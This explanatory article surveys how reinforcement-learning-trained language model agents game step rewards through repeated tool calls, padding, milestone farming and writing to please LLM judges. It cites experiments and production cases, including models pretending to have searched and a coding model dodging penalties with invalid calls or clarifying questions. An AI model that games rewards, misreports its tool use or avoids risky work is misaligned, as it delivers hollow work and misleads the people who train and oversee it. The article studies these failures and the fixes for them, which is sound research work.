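# How AI agents game step-by-step rewards: repetition, padding and milestone farming

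## Step rewards and how an agent can collect them without doing the task

A language model agent works through a task by taking actions, such as running a search, editing a file or calling a program, until it gives an answer or runs out of turns. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may receive the reward once, for the finished result, or for individual steps, such as each search, passed test or line of reasoning that looks sound.

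Rewarding an agent for individual steps can make long tasks easier to learn. It also lets the agent collect reward without doing the task, and some agents learn to do this, for instance by searching repeatedly without getting closer to an answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

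The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action given the situation so far. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus everything the model has generated since, and the rule is the probabilities the model assigns to each possible continuation (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). A *trajectory*, also called a rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the last. A *step* is any unit of the attempt that a developer can score by itself, such as a line of reasoning, a tool call or a turn.

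An *outcome reward* comes once, for the finished result. A *step reward*, also called a process reward or a dense reward, is any reward for an intermediate step. The *return* at a given step is the total reward from that step to the end of the attempt. Textbook definitions shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but Yang and colleagues note that nearly all language model training leaves the factor at 1, so a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. With a single score at the end, every step therefore has the same return. When steps also earn rewards, returns differ, and the return at an early step in a long attempt includes all the later step rewards.

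A return of 1.6 means little until there is something to compare it with. The *advantage* supplies the comparison: it measures how much better an attempt or a step scored than its comparison group, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. In GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), a widely used training method, the policy makes several attempts at one task and each attempt competes with the others. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, give the formula, which for attempt i in a group comes to

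A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

with a tiny constant added below the line to avoid division by zero. In the plain version, every token (word or fragment of a word) in the attempt receives the same advantage. A group whose attempts all score the same has an advantage of zero throughout, and the model learns nothing from it.

### Why developers pay for steps

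Singh and colleagues point out that this uniform treatment also penalizes the correct steps in a solution that goes wrong only in its last line. Conversely, *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes how training on a final score can reinforce redundant actions merely because they were part of a successful attempt. Deciding which actions deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as attempts get longer. Zhang's survey of the problem, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to over 100 turns and cites one software engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the whole trajectory gets one score, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, likewise finds that a single final reward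 becomes sparser and noisier per step as the task grows.

A more basic difficulty is that every attempt at a hard task may fail. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled attempts from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on several long tasks. They found that 96.5% of the attempts failed and 85.6% of the groups contained no success. Under a pure outcome reward, the model learns nothing from those groups. Yet human annotators and a strong language model found that 72.2% of the actions in the failed attempts still carried a usable signal, such as a valid operation or measurable progress. This is a good argument for step rewards, and probably the main one. The percentages come from a very small model early in its training, and a stronger model would fail less often on the same tasks, but developers also give stronger models harder tasks.

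The simplest step rewards come from a rule, where the program that runs the agent gives a fixed reward whenever it detects a certain action, such as a well-formed search. A *milestone reward* is given when the agent reaches a defined subgoal, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. A *checklist reward*, or rubric reward, comes from a list of criteria scored one by one. Zhang and colleagues use a checklist that a language model writes before training starts. The agent gains points for finding evidence and completing operations, and loses points for invalid actions.

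Other developers use a model to do the scoring. A *process reward model* (PRM) is trained to score each step of an attempt. Its training data may consist of human labels, as in PRM800K, a dataset of step-by-step annotations that Yang and colleagues describe. It may also consist of estimates that need no human labelling, made by sampling many continuations from a half-finished solution and counting how often they reach the right answer. An *LLM judge* is a language model that the developer prompts, without any special training, to score a step, a checklist item or a result.

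These sources differ considerably in what they can detect. A rule can confirm that a search took place, but usually not that it was worth making. A judge can in principle assess whether the search was worthwhile, but may be wrong. Yang and colleagues note that each added reward component gives the policy something new to exploit.

### What the sum pays for

The usual way to combine the two kinds of reward is to add them up. For an attempt with T steps,

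R = O + w · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where O is the outcome reward, r₁ to r_T are the step rewards, and w is a weight that the developer chooses. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, write the same thing more compactly, as the outcome plus a weight times a process term.

The sum in the brackets equals T times the average step reward. As long as that average stays above zero, a longer attempt earns more, whatever the extra steps accomplish. When the average is negative, the agent loses least by stopping. Li and Shi saw this when they trained agents on penalties alone, with no outcome reward, and task success fell to zero in every run.

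Suppose an agent that answers questions by searching receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for each search. An attempt with five searches and a right answer earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while an attempt with sixteen searches and no answer earns 1.6. Training uses only the total reward, so it favors the attempt that failed.

A right answer is worth ten searches here, so a failed attempt gets more reward than a successful one if it contains more than ten extra searches. Searching sixteen times and then answering correctly gets the most, 2.6, so an agent that can do both has no reason to withhold the answer, but it still has a reason to run eleven unnecessary searches. The problem is worst when the agent rarely finds the answer. If the policy gets a question right one time in fifty, the outcome reward adds an average of 0.02 per attempt, a fifth of the reward for a single search. Learning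 to search more is then easier than learning to answer, and it increases the reward immediately.

### A group in which every attempt fails

GRPO makes this worse in a way the totals alone do not show. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a hard question, with 2, 4, 8 and 16 searches, and all four fail. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is 0.536, which gives the advantages in the third column below. The last two columns repeat the calculation for the case where only the attempt with four searches finds the answer.

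| Searches | Reward if all fail | Advantage | Reward if the four-search attempt succeeds | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

In the failed group, the number of searches alone determines how the attempts rank by reward. Training strongly reinforces the sixteen-search attempt and discourages the two short ones, although none of the four helped the person who asked. When one attempt succeeds, the long failure still has the highest advantage, but that advantage drops from 1.6 to 1.1, and training also reinforces the attempt that found the answer.

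Cutting the reward for each search to 0.01 works well in the group with one success, where the successful attempt now has an advantage of 1.7 and the sixteen-search failure has one of −0.4. It does almost nothing in the failed group. The rewards there shrink tenfold to 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16, but so does their standard deviation, and dividing by it gives the same advantages as before. Some implementations subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and in those a smaller reward per search does reduce the advantages in the failed group.

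Li and Shi's analysis explains the pattern in general terms. Write S for the sum of step rewards. The spread of rewards within a group, which is what drives learning in GRPO, breaks down as

Var(R) = Var(O) + w² · Var(S) + 2w · Cov(O, S)

When every attempt fails, O is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms vanish and the whole signal comes from differences in S. Li and Shi present this as a benefit, and it is one in their illustration, where four attempts at a bug fix all fail the hidden test. The step term rewards running the tests or making measurable progress and penalizes destructive commands or edits to the test files, so the group still yields a useful update. This benefit depends on S tracking progress, because if S counts searches, the update trains the agent to search.

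The same result holds for a group in which every attempt succeeds. Adding 1 to all four rewards in the example leaves every advantage unchanged, so training pushes the agent just as strongly towards sixteen searches, even though a shorter route also gives the right answer. Such groups become common as a model improves. *PAPO* (2026) reports that with right-or-wrong rewards, the share of responses with no learning signal rose from about 40% to 69% during the training of Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, and attributes the rise to groups with uniform results. If a step reward is added to groups with uniform results, it alone determines which attempts are favoured. This leads to wasted work when every answer is right, but when every attempt fails, the agent can drift from the task altogether because the group has no success to counteract the step reward.

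### A bicycle and a boat

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem long before language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. "Shaping" means giving extra reward on the way to a hard objective. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward when it approached the goal and losing none when it moved away.

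Klassen (2016) works through the bicycle case with numbers in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed things up, the trainer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each trip there and back earns 1, and a little over a hundred such trips earn more than riding straight to the goal. The standard remedy is potential-based shaping, which takes away as much for a move back as it adds for the move forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked it out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

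OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the better-known case, in which an agent played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress round the track. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they had included the game in an internal benchmark. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it steered in a wide circle, timed to knock over each target just as it came back. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than it could have by finishing the course normally.

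Some later accounts, such as DeepMind (2020), describe the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a bonus that the trainers added. According to OpenAI, the targets were the game's own scoring system, which the researchers used unchanged. The difference matters a little for language model agents, because a developer who adopts a ready-made environment can also adopt a farmable reward without ever deciding to reward steps.

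DeepMind's explanation, that the step rewards changed which policy was best, holds either way. The boat had learned its task extremely well as the score defined it, and a more capable learning algorithm would have had the same incentive to circle. The same is true of the search agent above, which earns more reward for sixteen searches and no answer than for five searches and a right answer.

### Four forms of gaming

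Language model agents have more ways to collect step rewards than an agent steering a boat, because they write text, call many different tools and are often scored by a language model. They game these rewards in four ways, which can occur together in one attempt.

*Repeating* means performing a rewarded action again after it has stopped being useful. The boat in its lagoon is the clearest example, and the search agent that sends near-identical queries is another. Agents can exploit any reward in this way if it scores each step without regard to earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one part of their checklist reward can give credit repeatedly for actions that satisfy the same item.

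*Padding* means adding steps that earn reward but do not help complete the task. An agent may split one line of reasoning into five steps, restate the question, or recheck a result. Because these steps may look different from each other, a filter for duplicates will miss much of the padding.

*Ticking items without progress* means meeting a milestone or checklist criterion as written without advancing the task. If an item rewards running the test suite, an agent can run it before changing any code. If another rewards creating a report file, an empty file may be enough. The scorer can be accurate in both cases, since the tests did run and the file does exist. The flaw is in the items, which don't require progress toward the goal.

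*Pleasing the scoring model* means writing steps that a PRM or an LLM judge rates highly whether or not they are correct. Yang and colleagues warn that step-level rewards can lead a model to imitate the surface of rigorous reasoning, for example by inserting transition words and logical markers. They also list a bias towards wordy answers among the known weaknesses of LLM judges. *VeriGate* (2026) places the danger in hard problems, where almost every attempt scores zero on the final-answer check and developers are tempted to use a learned step score instead. These are failed groups like those in the search example, but here an agent can earn the most reward without taking more steps than the others, if the scorer overrates the steps it takes.

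## What agents do when tool calls earn reward

Repeated tool calls are the easiest form of gaming to measure, because a program can count them. The clearest measurement comes from *One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trained small language models to answer chemistry questions with software tools, such as one that looks up a compound's database number and another that turns the number into a molecular weight. Each question comes with a reference list of the two to six calls (3.15 on average) that solve it. The researchers mainly wanted to replace an older system that needed four models and a tree search, but they also compared several ways of scoring the calls, and one of them went badly wrong.

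They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for 100 steps with GRPO, without first showing it worked examples. The reward was *recall*, the share of the reference calls that the agent made with the right tool name and arguments. A program computed it once per attempt from the list of calls. Extra calls did not lower the reward, and the final answer did not affect it.

After training, the model made 18.33 calls per question, nearly six times the reference average. Of these calls, 49.6% went to a tool it had already used on the same question. In 97% of attempts, it used up its budget without giving an answer. Its recall on tool names was 98.25%, the highest in the comparison, but its *precision*, the share of its calls that match the reference, was 19.70%.

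On the same 200 test questions, the untrained model had a recall of 86.17% and a precision of 85.09%, and it answered 54% of the questions correctly. Training raised recall by 12 points, but it lowered precision by 65 points and produced a model that hardly ever answers.

A "repeat" in these figures means a second use of the same tool, though the arguments may differ. The reward would encourage such repeats, since a call matches only if its arguments are right, and an agent can search for the right ones by trying several. The average of 18.33 exceeds the stated limit of 16 turns with one call each, so either some turns contained several calls or the count and the limit use different definitions.

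The search agent in the earlier example earned 0.1 for every search, without limit. Recall is a milder reward, because it stops at 100% and an exact repeat of a successful call adds nothing. The chemistry agent still kept making calls, because another call might match a missing item on the reference list and could not lower the reward, whereas an answer would end the attempt. Rewarding some calls and penalising none is therefore enough to produce this behaviour.

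### What a charge for extra calls changes

Dariani and colleagues removed the problem by replacing recall with *F1*, a standard score that combines precision and recall (it is their harmonic mean). If an agent makes n calls, m of them match, and the reference list has L calls, then precision is m/n, recall is m/L, and

F1 = 2m / (n + L)

Suppose the reference list has three calls.

| Attempt | Calls | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
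|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three calls, one wrong | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Eighteen calls, all three matches among them | 18 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| The three right calls | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the reward is recall, the attempt with eighteen calls scores as high as the perfect attempt and higher than the attempt with one mistake, but when the reward is F1, it scores the lowest of the three.

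The formula also shows when another call stops raising the expected reward. If a call has a probability p of matching an item still missing from the list, it raises recall by p/L on average and can never lower it. Under F1, the average score after the call is 2(m + p) / (n + 1 + L), which is higher than the current score only if p is greater than m / (n + L), or half the current F1. With a three-item list, an agent with two matches from three calls has an F1 of 0.67, so a fourth call raises its expected score only if the chance of a match is better than one in three. An agent with no matches has an F1 of zero, which another call can't lower, so the penalty for extra calls does not discourage early exploration. Once the agent has all three matches, every further call lowers its reward.

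The measured results agree with the arithmetic. Dariani and colleagues tested three rewards that contained a precision term. Agents trained on them made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question, returned to a tool they had already used in 0.6% to 3.9% of calls, and always finished with an answer. The version that scores tool names and arguments reached a precision of 94.33% and a recall of 89.98%. It answered 60% of the questions correctly, up from 54% before training. Its reward did not depend on the answer, but it made it worthwhile to stop calling tools, which the agent did by answering.

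Rewarding the answer added little. One of the three versions also rewarded the agent for repeating the values that the tools returned, but only if it copied them exactly. The model reported 92% of numerical values to within 1% but only 57% exactly, so this part of the reward often penalised good answers. Training with it was the least stable. The comparison does not show whether an answer reward that did not require exact values would have stopped the excessive tool calls.

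This remedy requires a list of the right calls, which is available for a chemistry benchmark but usually not for an open-ended research question. Without such a list, a developer can still penalize calls that look wasteful. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) does this for coding agents, which may otherwise rerun one test command several times to satisfy a judge.

### Waste is not proof of gaming

The chemistry result is convincing because only the reward changed between the runs. A count of wasted calls, like the one that follows, is much weaker evidence. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants. In 183 attempts (82.8%), at least one call was unnecessary or could have been merged with an adjacent one. Across all the attempts, 68% of calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

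Those striking figures could arise without any reward for calls. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that a model rewarded only for right answers can waste calls too, since extra calls don't lower its reward as long as the answer stays right. To show that an agent is gaming a reward, researchers need either a comparison between rewards or a developer who went back and found the fault.

### Calls whose results make no difference

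Counting calls also fails to detect an agent that makes a reasonable number of calls but ignores the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this behavior in *Proof-of-Use*, using research agents that answer questions by searching several sources over many turns. They define *tool-call hacking* as a policy earning high reward by making correctly formatted calls and giving correct answers, while its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return.

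The definition covers only tools that retrieve information. An agent can run a search, ignore the results, answer from what it learned in earlier training, and still be right, but if it runs a program and gets the wrong number, the error is usually visible.

Ma and colleagues describe two recurring patterns. In one, the agent uses a single tool or a fixed template for almost everything. In the other, its reasoning and answers stay the same even when someone changes the content of the search results in a way that should matter.

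They measured the narrowing directly by retraining DeepResearcher, an existing research agent that could search the web and read pages, from scratch with an additional source of information. The reward combined scores for correct format and for the answer. In a sample of 1,000 attempts per test set, 94.6% of the retrained agent's calls went to web search and 3.2% to the tool that reads pages. A language model graded its answers as less accurate than the original DeepResearcher's on five of seven question sets, by 2.4 to 3.2 points, and slightly more accurate on the other two. The agent clearly got little from its new source, though relying heavily on web search could be sensible if the short extracts it returns are often enough to answer the question.

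The evidence that answers do not depend on tool results is weaker. Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content" but kept its structure, and DeepResearcher continued as if the tool had returned the information it needed. They write that this behaviour is consistent across queries, but they give only one example and no rate. The test is also extreme, since an agent that does not react to an empty result might still use a real document.

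They argue that this happens because existing training signals reward calling a tool more than using what it returns. This is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. The baseline's reward scores only format and the answer, with nothing added per call, and the ablations (runs that leave out one component at a time) vary the new method's rewards, not the baseline's. They also offer a different explanation, that web search happened to lead to right answers early in training and so displaced the other tools. If so, the outcome reward is at fault.

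### Making the agent show what it used

The remedy in *Proof-of-Use* gives every retrieved document an identifier. At each step after the first, the agent must begin by stating whether the last results were helpful and, if so, which documents it relies on. The reward is the average of three scores.

The citation score is based on the form of each step. A step scores +1 if its tags are valid, its verdict fits its citations and the cited documents exist, and −1 otherwise. The attempt's score is the mean over its steps, so an attempt does not score higher for being longer. An attempt with no tool calls earns nothing from this score.

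An agent could pass that check by citing any document at random, so the evidence score tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the cited text. The training program replaces the cited documents with unrelated material and measures how far the model's probability of judging the results helpful drops. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, and no change earns nothing. If the agent had called the results unhelpful, the program inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in that probability. In the main experiments, it does this for at most one step per attempt to limit computation.

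Early in training, the answer score mostly reflects how well the cited evidence supports the answer, as rated by a language model. As the agent becomes more accurate, the score depends more on whether the answer is correct.

The resulting agent beat the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven question sets, by 4.2 to 10.6 points when a language model graded the answers and by 0.6 to 7.6 points on a score that counts words in common with the reference answer. The new agent also lost fewer points when the researchers added a useless tool to a set of biomedical questions. Its score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. The full method also did better than imitation alone, scoring 67.2 on HotpotQA, one of the question sets, against 45.5 for an agent that had learned only from demonstrations written by GPT-5 in the same format.

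These results show a better research agent, but they are only indirect evidence that its answers now depend on its sources. The evidence score tests how well the agent judges the documents, and an agent could learn to judge them well and still answer from memory. A more direct test would measure how often the answer changes when the evidence changes.

### Paying for the best of many tries

Models that work with images offer a cleaner comparison. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) taught a model to zoom in on pictures, rotate them and draw on them. They had good reason to reward tool use, because a model rewarded only for correct answers stayed near one call per question. Their first stage of training therefore scored the calls themselves against known solutions, such as the box around the object in question.

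When this reward was based on the best call anywhere in the attempt, the agent learned to make a great many calls, a lot of them redundant. When it was based only on the call that produced the image the agent named in its answer, the agent made few calls and explored little. An equal mix of the two versions led to call rates in between.

Dong and colleagues attribute the high rate to every call earning reward, useful or not. But their formula uses only the highest score in the attempt, so an extra call adds reward only if it beats the best one so far. This still encourages more calls. If each zoom were equally likely to score anything between 0 and 1, the best of n zooms would average n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one zoom, 0.75 for three and 0.9 for nine. As in the chemistry experiment, extra tries can raise the reward but never lower it. When the reward depends on the image the agent names,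 extra tries help only if the agent can tell which one worked.

The model kept calling tools after the reward for doing so was removed. In a second stage, the researchers rewarded only correct answers in the right format, yet the model that had been through the first stage still made about three to five calls per question. They interpret this as a lasting skill rather than reward hacking, which is fair for their mixed reward. But a wasteful habit might well persist in the same way, so dropping a step reward late in training may not undo what the agent learned from it.

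The same project also produced an agent that skipped its tools. In one exercise, the model had to turn a document the right way up and name the corrected image. Some training documents were already upright, so the original image was the right answer for those. The model learned to name the original every time without rotating anything. The researchers stopped this by training only on documents that needed turning.

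### Two production systems

Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models in ChatGPT sometimes used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search. OpenAI traced this "calculator hacking" to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. It also reported that the behaviour accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deception in actual use. The diagnosis is OpenAI's own and isn't based on a controlled comparison, but OpenAI could inspect the reward.

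In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a grader model to measure how often the behavior appeared in samples of real conversations with later models. They found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 and 35.2 with GPT-5.4, or about one turn in 2,800. These rates don't show whether the same bug was still the cause. The researchers had also tried to forecast the GPT-5.4 rate by rerunning old conversations with the new model. Their forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 was 21 times too low, their largest error across 20 categories. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system.

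The other production case is Composer, the software company Cursor's coding model. Cursor trains it partly on real sessions, turning users' reactions into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

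Here, a broken call let the agent avoid a penalty but earned it no reward. The mechanism is probably indirect, since the model cannot learn from discarded examples. Training made ordinary failures on hard tasks less likely but did not discourage broken calls, so their share could grow. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

Jackson and colleagues describe a similar problem with editing. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits to a user's code, and Composer could not be penalised for code it had not written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some such questions are welcome, but the reward kept favouring them over risky edits, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply until the company noticed and changed the reward. The post does not give the frequency of the broken calls. In both cases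 the company found and closed the gap in its reward, which is better evidence of the cause than a count of odd behaviour would be.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later version of the model that was penalized for poor tool calls, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. It also mentions that the model at one point began to use only the terminal, the tool for running commands. This resembles the narrowing in research agents, but the report gives no cause, so the change cannot count as a case of gaming.

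The new version also incurs a penalty for length, which includes the number of tool calls and turns. Each further call adds less to the penalty as the attempt gets longer. With illustrative settings (k = 1 and q = 0.5 in Cursor's formula, counting only calls), the fourth call adds 0.47 and the hundredth adds 0.10. This gives the agent a stronger reason to finish an easy request quickly than to cut a long task short. Unlike the precision term in the chemistry experiment, the penalty doesn't require a list of correct calls, but it is the same for useful and useless calls.

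Cursor also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because the division greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct.

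## What agents do when milestones and checklist items earn reward

Developers can reward what tool calls achieve rather than the calls themselves. They can reward milestones, such as opening the right app, or checklist items, such as including a clear warning in a medical answer. An agent can't earn these rewards just by running more searches, but it can earn them without finishing the task.

### Milestones an agent can reach twice

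To compute a milestone reward, a program checks after each step whether the agent has just completed a subgoal, and adds a fixed amount if it has. The program may read the environment's state, compare a description of the action with a list, or query a language model.

Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen must put a heated potato on the table. It earns 0.2 for picking the potato up, 0.2 for heating it, 0.2 for putting it on the table and 1 for finishing the task, so completing the task earns 1.6 in total. If the agent instead spends 30 steps picking the potato up and putting it back, it reaches the first milestone 15 times and earns 3.0. Counting each milestone only once cuts the reward for this loop to 0.2. Alternatively, subtracting 0.2 each time the agent puts the potato back cuts it to zero.

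Rewarding each milestone only once does not help when a milestone is easy to reach but far from the goal. An agent that rarely finishes gets most of its reward from early milestones and learns those first. GRPO partly corrects this, because a milestone that every attempt in a group reaches no longer affects the advantages. Milestones on a poor route do more lasting harm. If a phone agent earns reward for scrolling to an entry that it could have found with the search bar, training favours scrolling.

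### Three designs for milestones

Researchers have documented milestone farming much less thoroughly than repeated tool calls. Three training methods from 2026 define milestones in ways that could limit it. Their papers mostly report task success, and none reports how often an agent earns reward for the same milestone more than once, though the formulas indicate whether it could.

In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) base milestones on observable changes in the environment. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, their method BEACON registers a milestone when the agent picks up or heats an object. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the milestones are page changes that lead towards the right product. The step that reaches a milestone earns the full milestone reward, the step before it earns 95% of that, the one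 before that about 90%, and so on back to the previous milestone. Steps after the last milestone earn nothing.

BEACON then adds two advantages. One compares the final results of whole attempts, as GRPO does. The other compares each step's milestone reward with the average reward per step on the same stretch, taken over the attempts that reached the milestone ending that stretch.

Wang and colleagues don't say that a milestone counts only once, so picking up the same object again could register as a new one. The gain would be smaller than in the potato example, because BEACON does not add up milestone rewards over the attempt. If no other attempt reached as many milestones, the average comes from the looping attempt alone, and the advantages on each extra stretch sum to zero. If others did, the loop could still earn more per step, because steps close to a milestone earn the most. With a milestone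 reward of 1, a two-step loop averages 0.98 per step, while ten steps of real work average 0.80.

The closest result to milestone farming in these papers comes from BEACON's ablations. With a small Qwen model, BEACON completed 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed the advantage based on final results and left only the milestone part, success fell to 23.4%, far below the 72.8% that GRPO reached using only the final result. Their explanation is that milestone rewards alone can reinforce actions that reach a subgoal but lead to failure later. They do not describe what the failing agents did, so the agents may have repeated milestones, or may have had no reason to finish the task after the last one. The same change in WebShop lowered success only from 75.6% to 67.9%, still well above GRPO's 56.8%. They attribute the difference to WebShop's milestones, which line up more closely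 with a successful purchase. Each figure comes from one training seed and 128 test attempts, but a drop of 68 points is too large for the test sample to explain.

*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers milestones from the agent's attempts. For each task, the training program merges eight attempts into a map of the situations they passed through. A situation becomes a candidate milestone if successful attempts visited it. Its weight depends partly on how much higher the success rate is among attempts that visited it than among all attempts. If half of all attempts succeed, but four of the five that visited a situation do, that part of the weight is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. MileGPO also checks whether the step into the milestone brought the agent closer to the goal, and whether that step did better than other steps from the same place.

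Under this rule, an agent can earn credit for the same milestone twice. A milestone with the highest weight has a value of 1 on arrival and 0.2 one step away, so stepping in earns 0.8. Stepping out should subtract 0.8, but MileGPO sets negative changes to zero, and stepping back in earns another 0.8. The bicycle agent of 1998 had the same one-way reward. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the credit is one-sided but do not test for loops. MileGPO has some protection, because it compares each step only with other steps from the same situation and also rewards closeness to the finished task. It also penalises moves towards "traps", partly by counting how often failed attempts revisit a situation. But a situation counts as a trap only if no successful attempt visited it, so this penalty would miss a loop around a real milestone.

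The ablation gives good reason to weight milestones by evidence. The baseline, GraphGPO, is an earlier method that uses no milestones and credits each step by how close it brings the agent to finishing the task.

| Method | Success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks | Success in WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Milestones, all with equal weight | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Milestones weighted by success | 90.9% | 77.2% |
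| Full MileGPO, with the check on each step | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Equally weighted milestones did slightly worse than no milestones in both environments, though the WebShop difference is within the noise. The fact that successful agents passed through a situation is evidently not a good enough reason to reward other agents for reaching it.

Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, train agents that operate a phone through its screen. GPT-4o turns a successful attempt into an ordered list of milestones and revises the list when a later success takes a better route. This addresses the scrolling problem because GPT-4o drops milestones on the long route once an agent finds the search bar.

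A pointer marks the next milestone, and only that one can match. After a match the pointer moves on, so the agent cannot collect the same milestone twice. The weaker part is the matching, which a small language model does by comparing the description of the agent's action with the wording of the milestone. The model was right on 81.3% of 500 hand-labelled pairs. It does not check the phone's state, so a tap that had no effect could still count.

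Failed attempts can also earn reward for useless steps. Besides the bonus for each match, every step of a failed attempt earns a reward equal to the share of milestones the attempt reached. If an attempt reaches three of four milestones and then wanders for ten steps, each of those ten steps earns 0.75 before weighting, while an ordinary step of an attempt that reached one milestone earns 0.25. In a group of failed attempts, training therefore reinforces the wandering along with the progress. Yet Zheng and colleagues found that removing this milestone-share reward lowered success more than any other change they made to the reward's components.

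With a 7-billion-parameter model, the full method completed 44.0% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark. The model completed 39.7% when it was rewarded only for the final result, and 36.2% when GPT-4o also scored each step. The benefit of adapting the milestones is less clear. With a fixed list written by people, the model completed 41.4%, only three tasks fewer out of 116, and on a second benchmark the fixed list did better, at 63.0% against 61.1%. Tripling the weight of the milestone reward lowered success. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the intermediate rewards began to overshadow the task.

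### Checklist items that an agent satisfies with words

A checklist reward is usually a weighted share of satisfied items. With n items,

score = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

where w is the weight of an item and s is 1 if the work satisfies it and 0 if not. Where an LLM judge decides an item, the agent can gain by changing how the work reads. If an item asks whether an answer covers all the user's needs, a judge may accept an answer that merely claims to.

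Reward hacking is hard to measure in ordinary training because a rising score may reflect better work, a flaw in the judge, or both. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. One judge scored each answer against its checklist from 0 to 1, and another added 0.5 if the answer contained a particular irrelevant feature. The model in training received the sum, but the researchers could track each part separately.

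The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on either instruction-following tasks or health questions. Each run gave a bonus for one irrelevant feature: certain words, friendly closing phrases, a fixed format, or praise of the answer itself. Testing each feature on both types of task made eight runs, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of them. In the other two, friendly closings on instruction tasks and a fixed format on health questions, the feature was probably too rare at the start for the model to discover it.

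The researchers dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the bonus added around 0.1 to the average score and the feature appeared in a sizeable share of the top-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most common starting step. The test scores in the table come from separate benchmarks, IFBench for instructions and HealthBench for health.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Hacking starts at step | Test score before training | After training without the bonus | After training with it |
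|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| Health | Friendly closings | 68 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |

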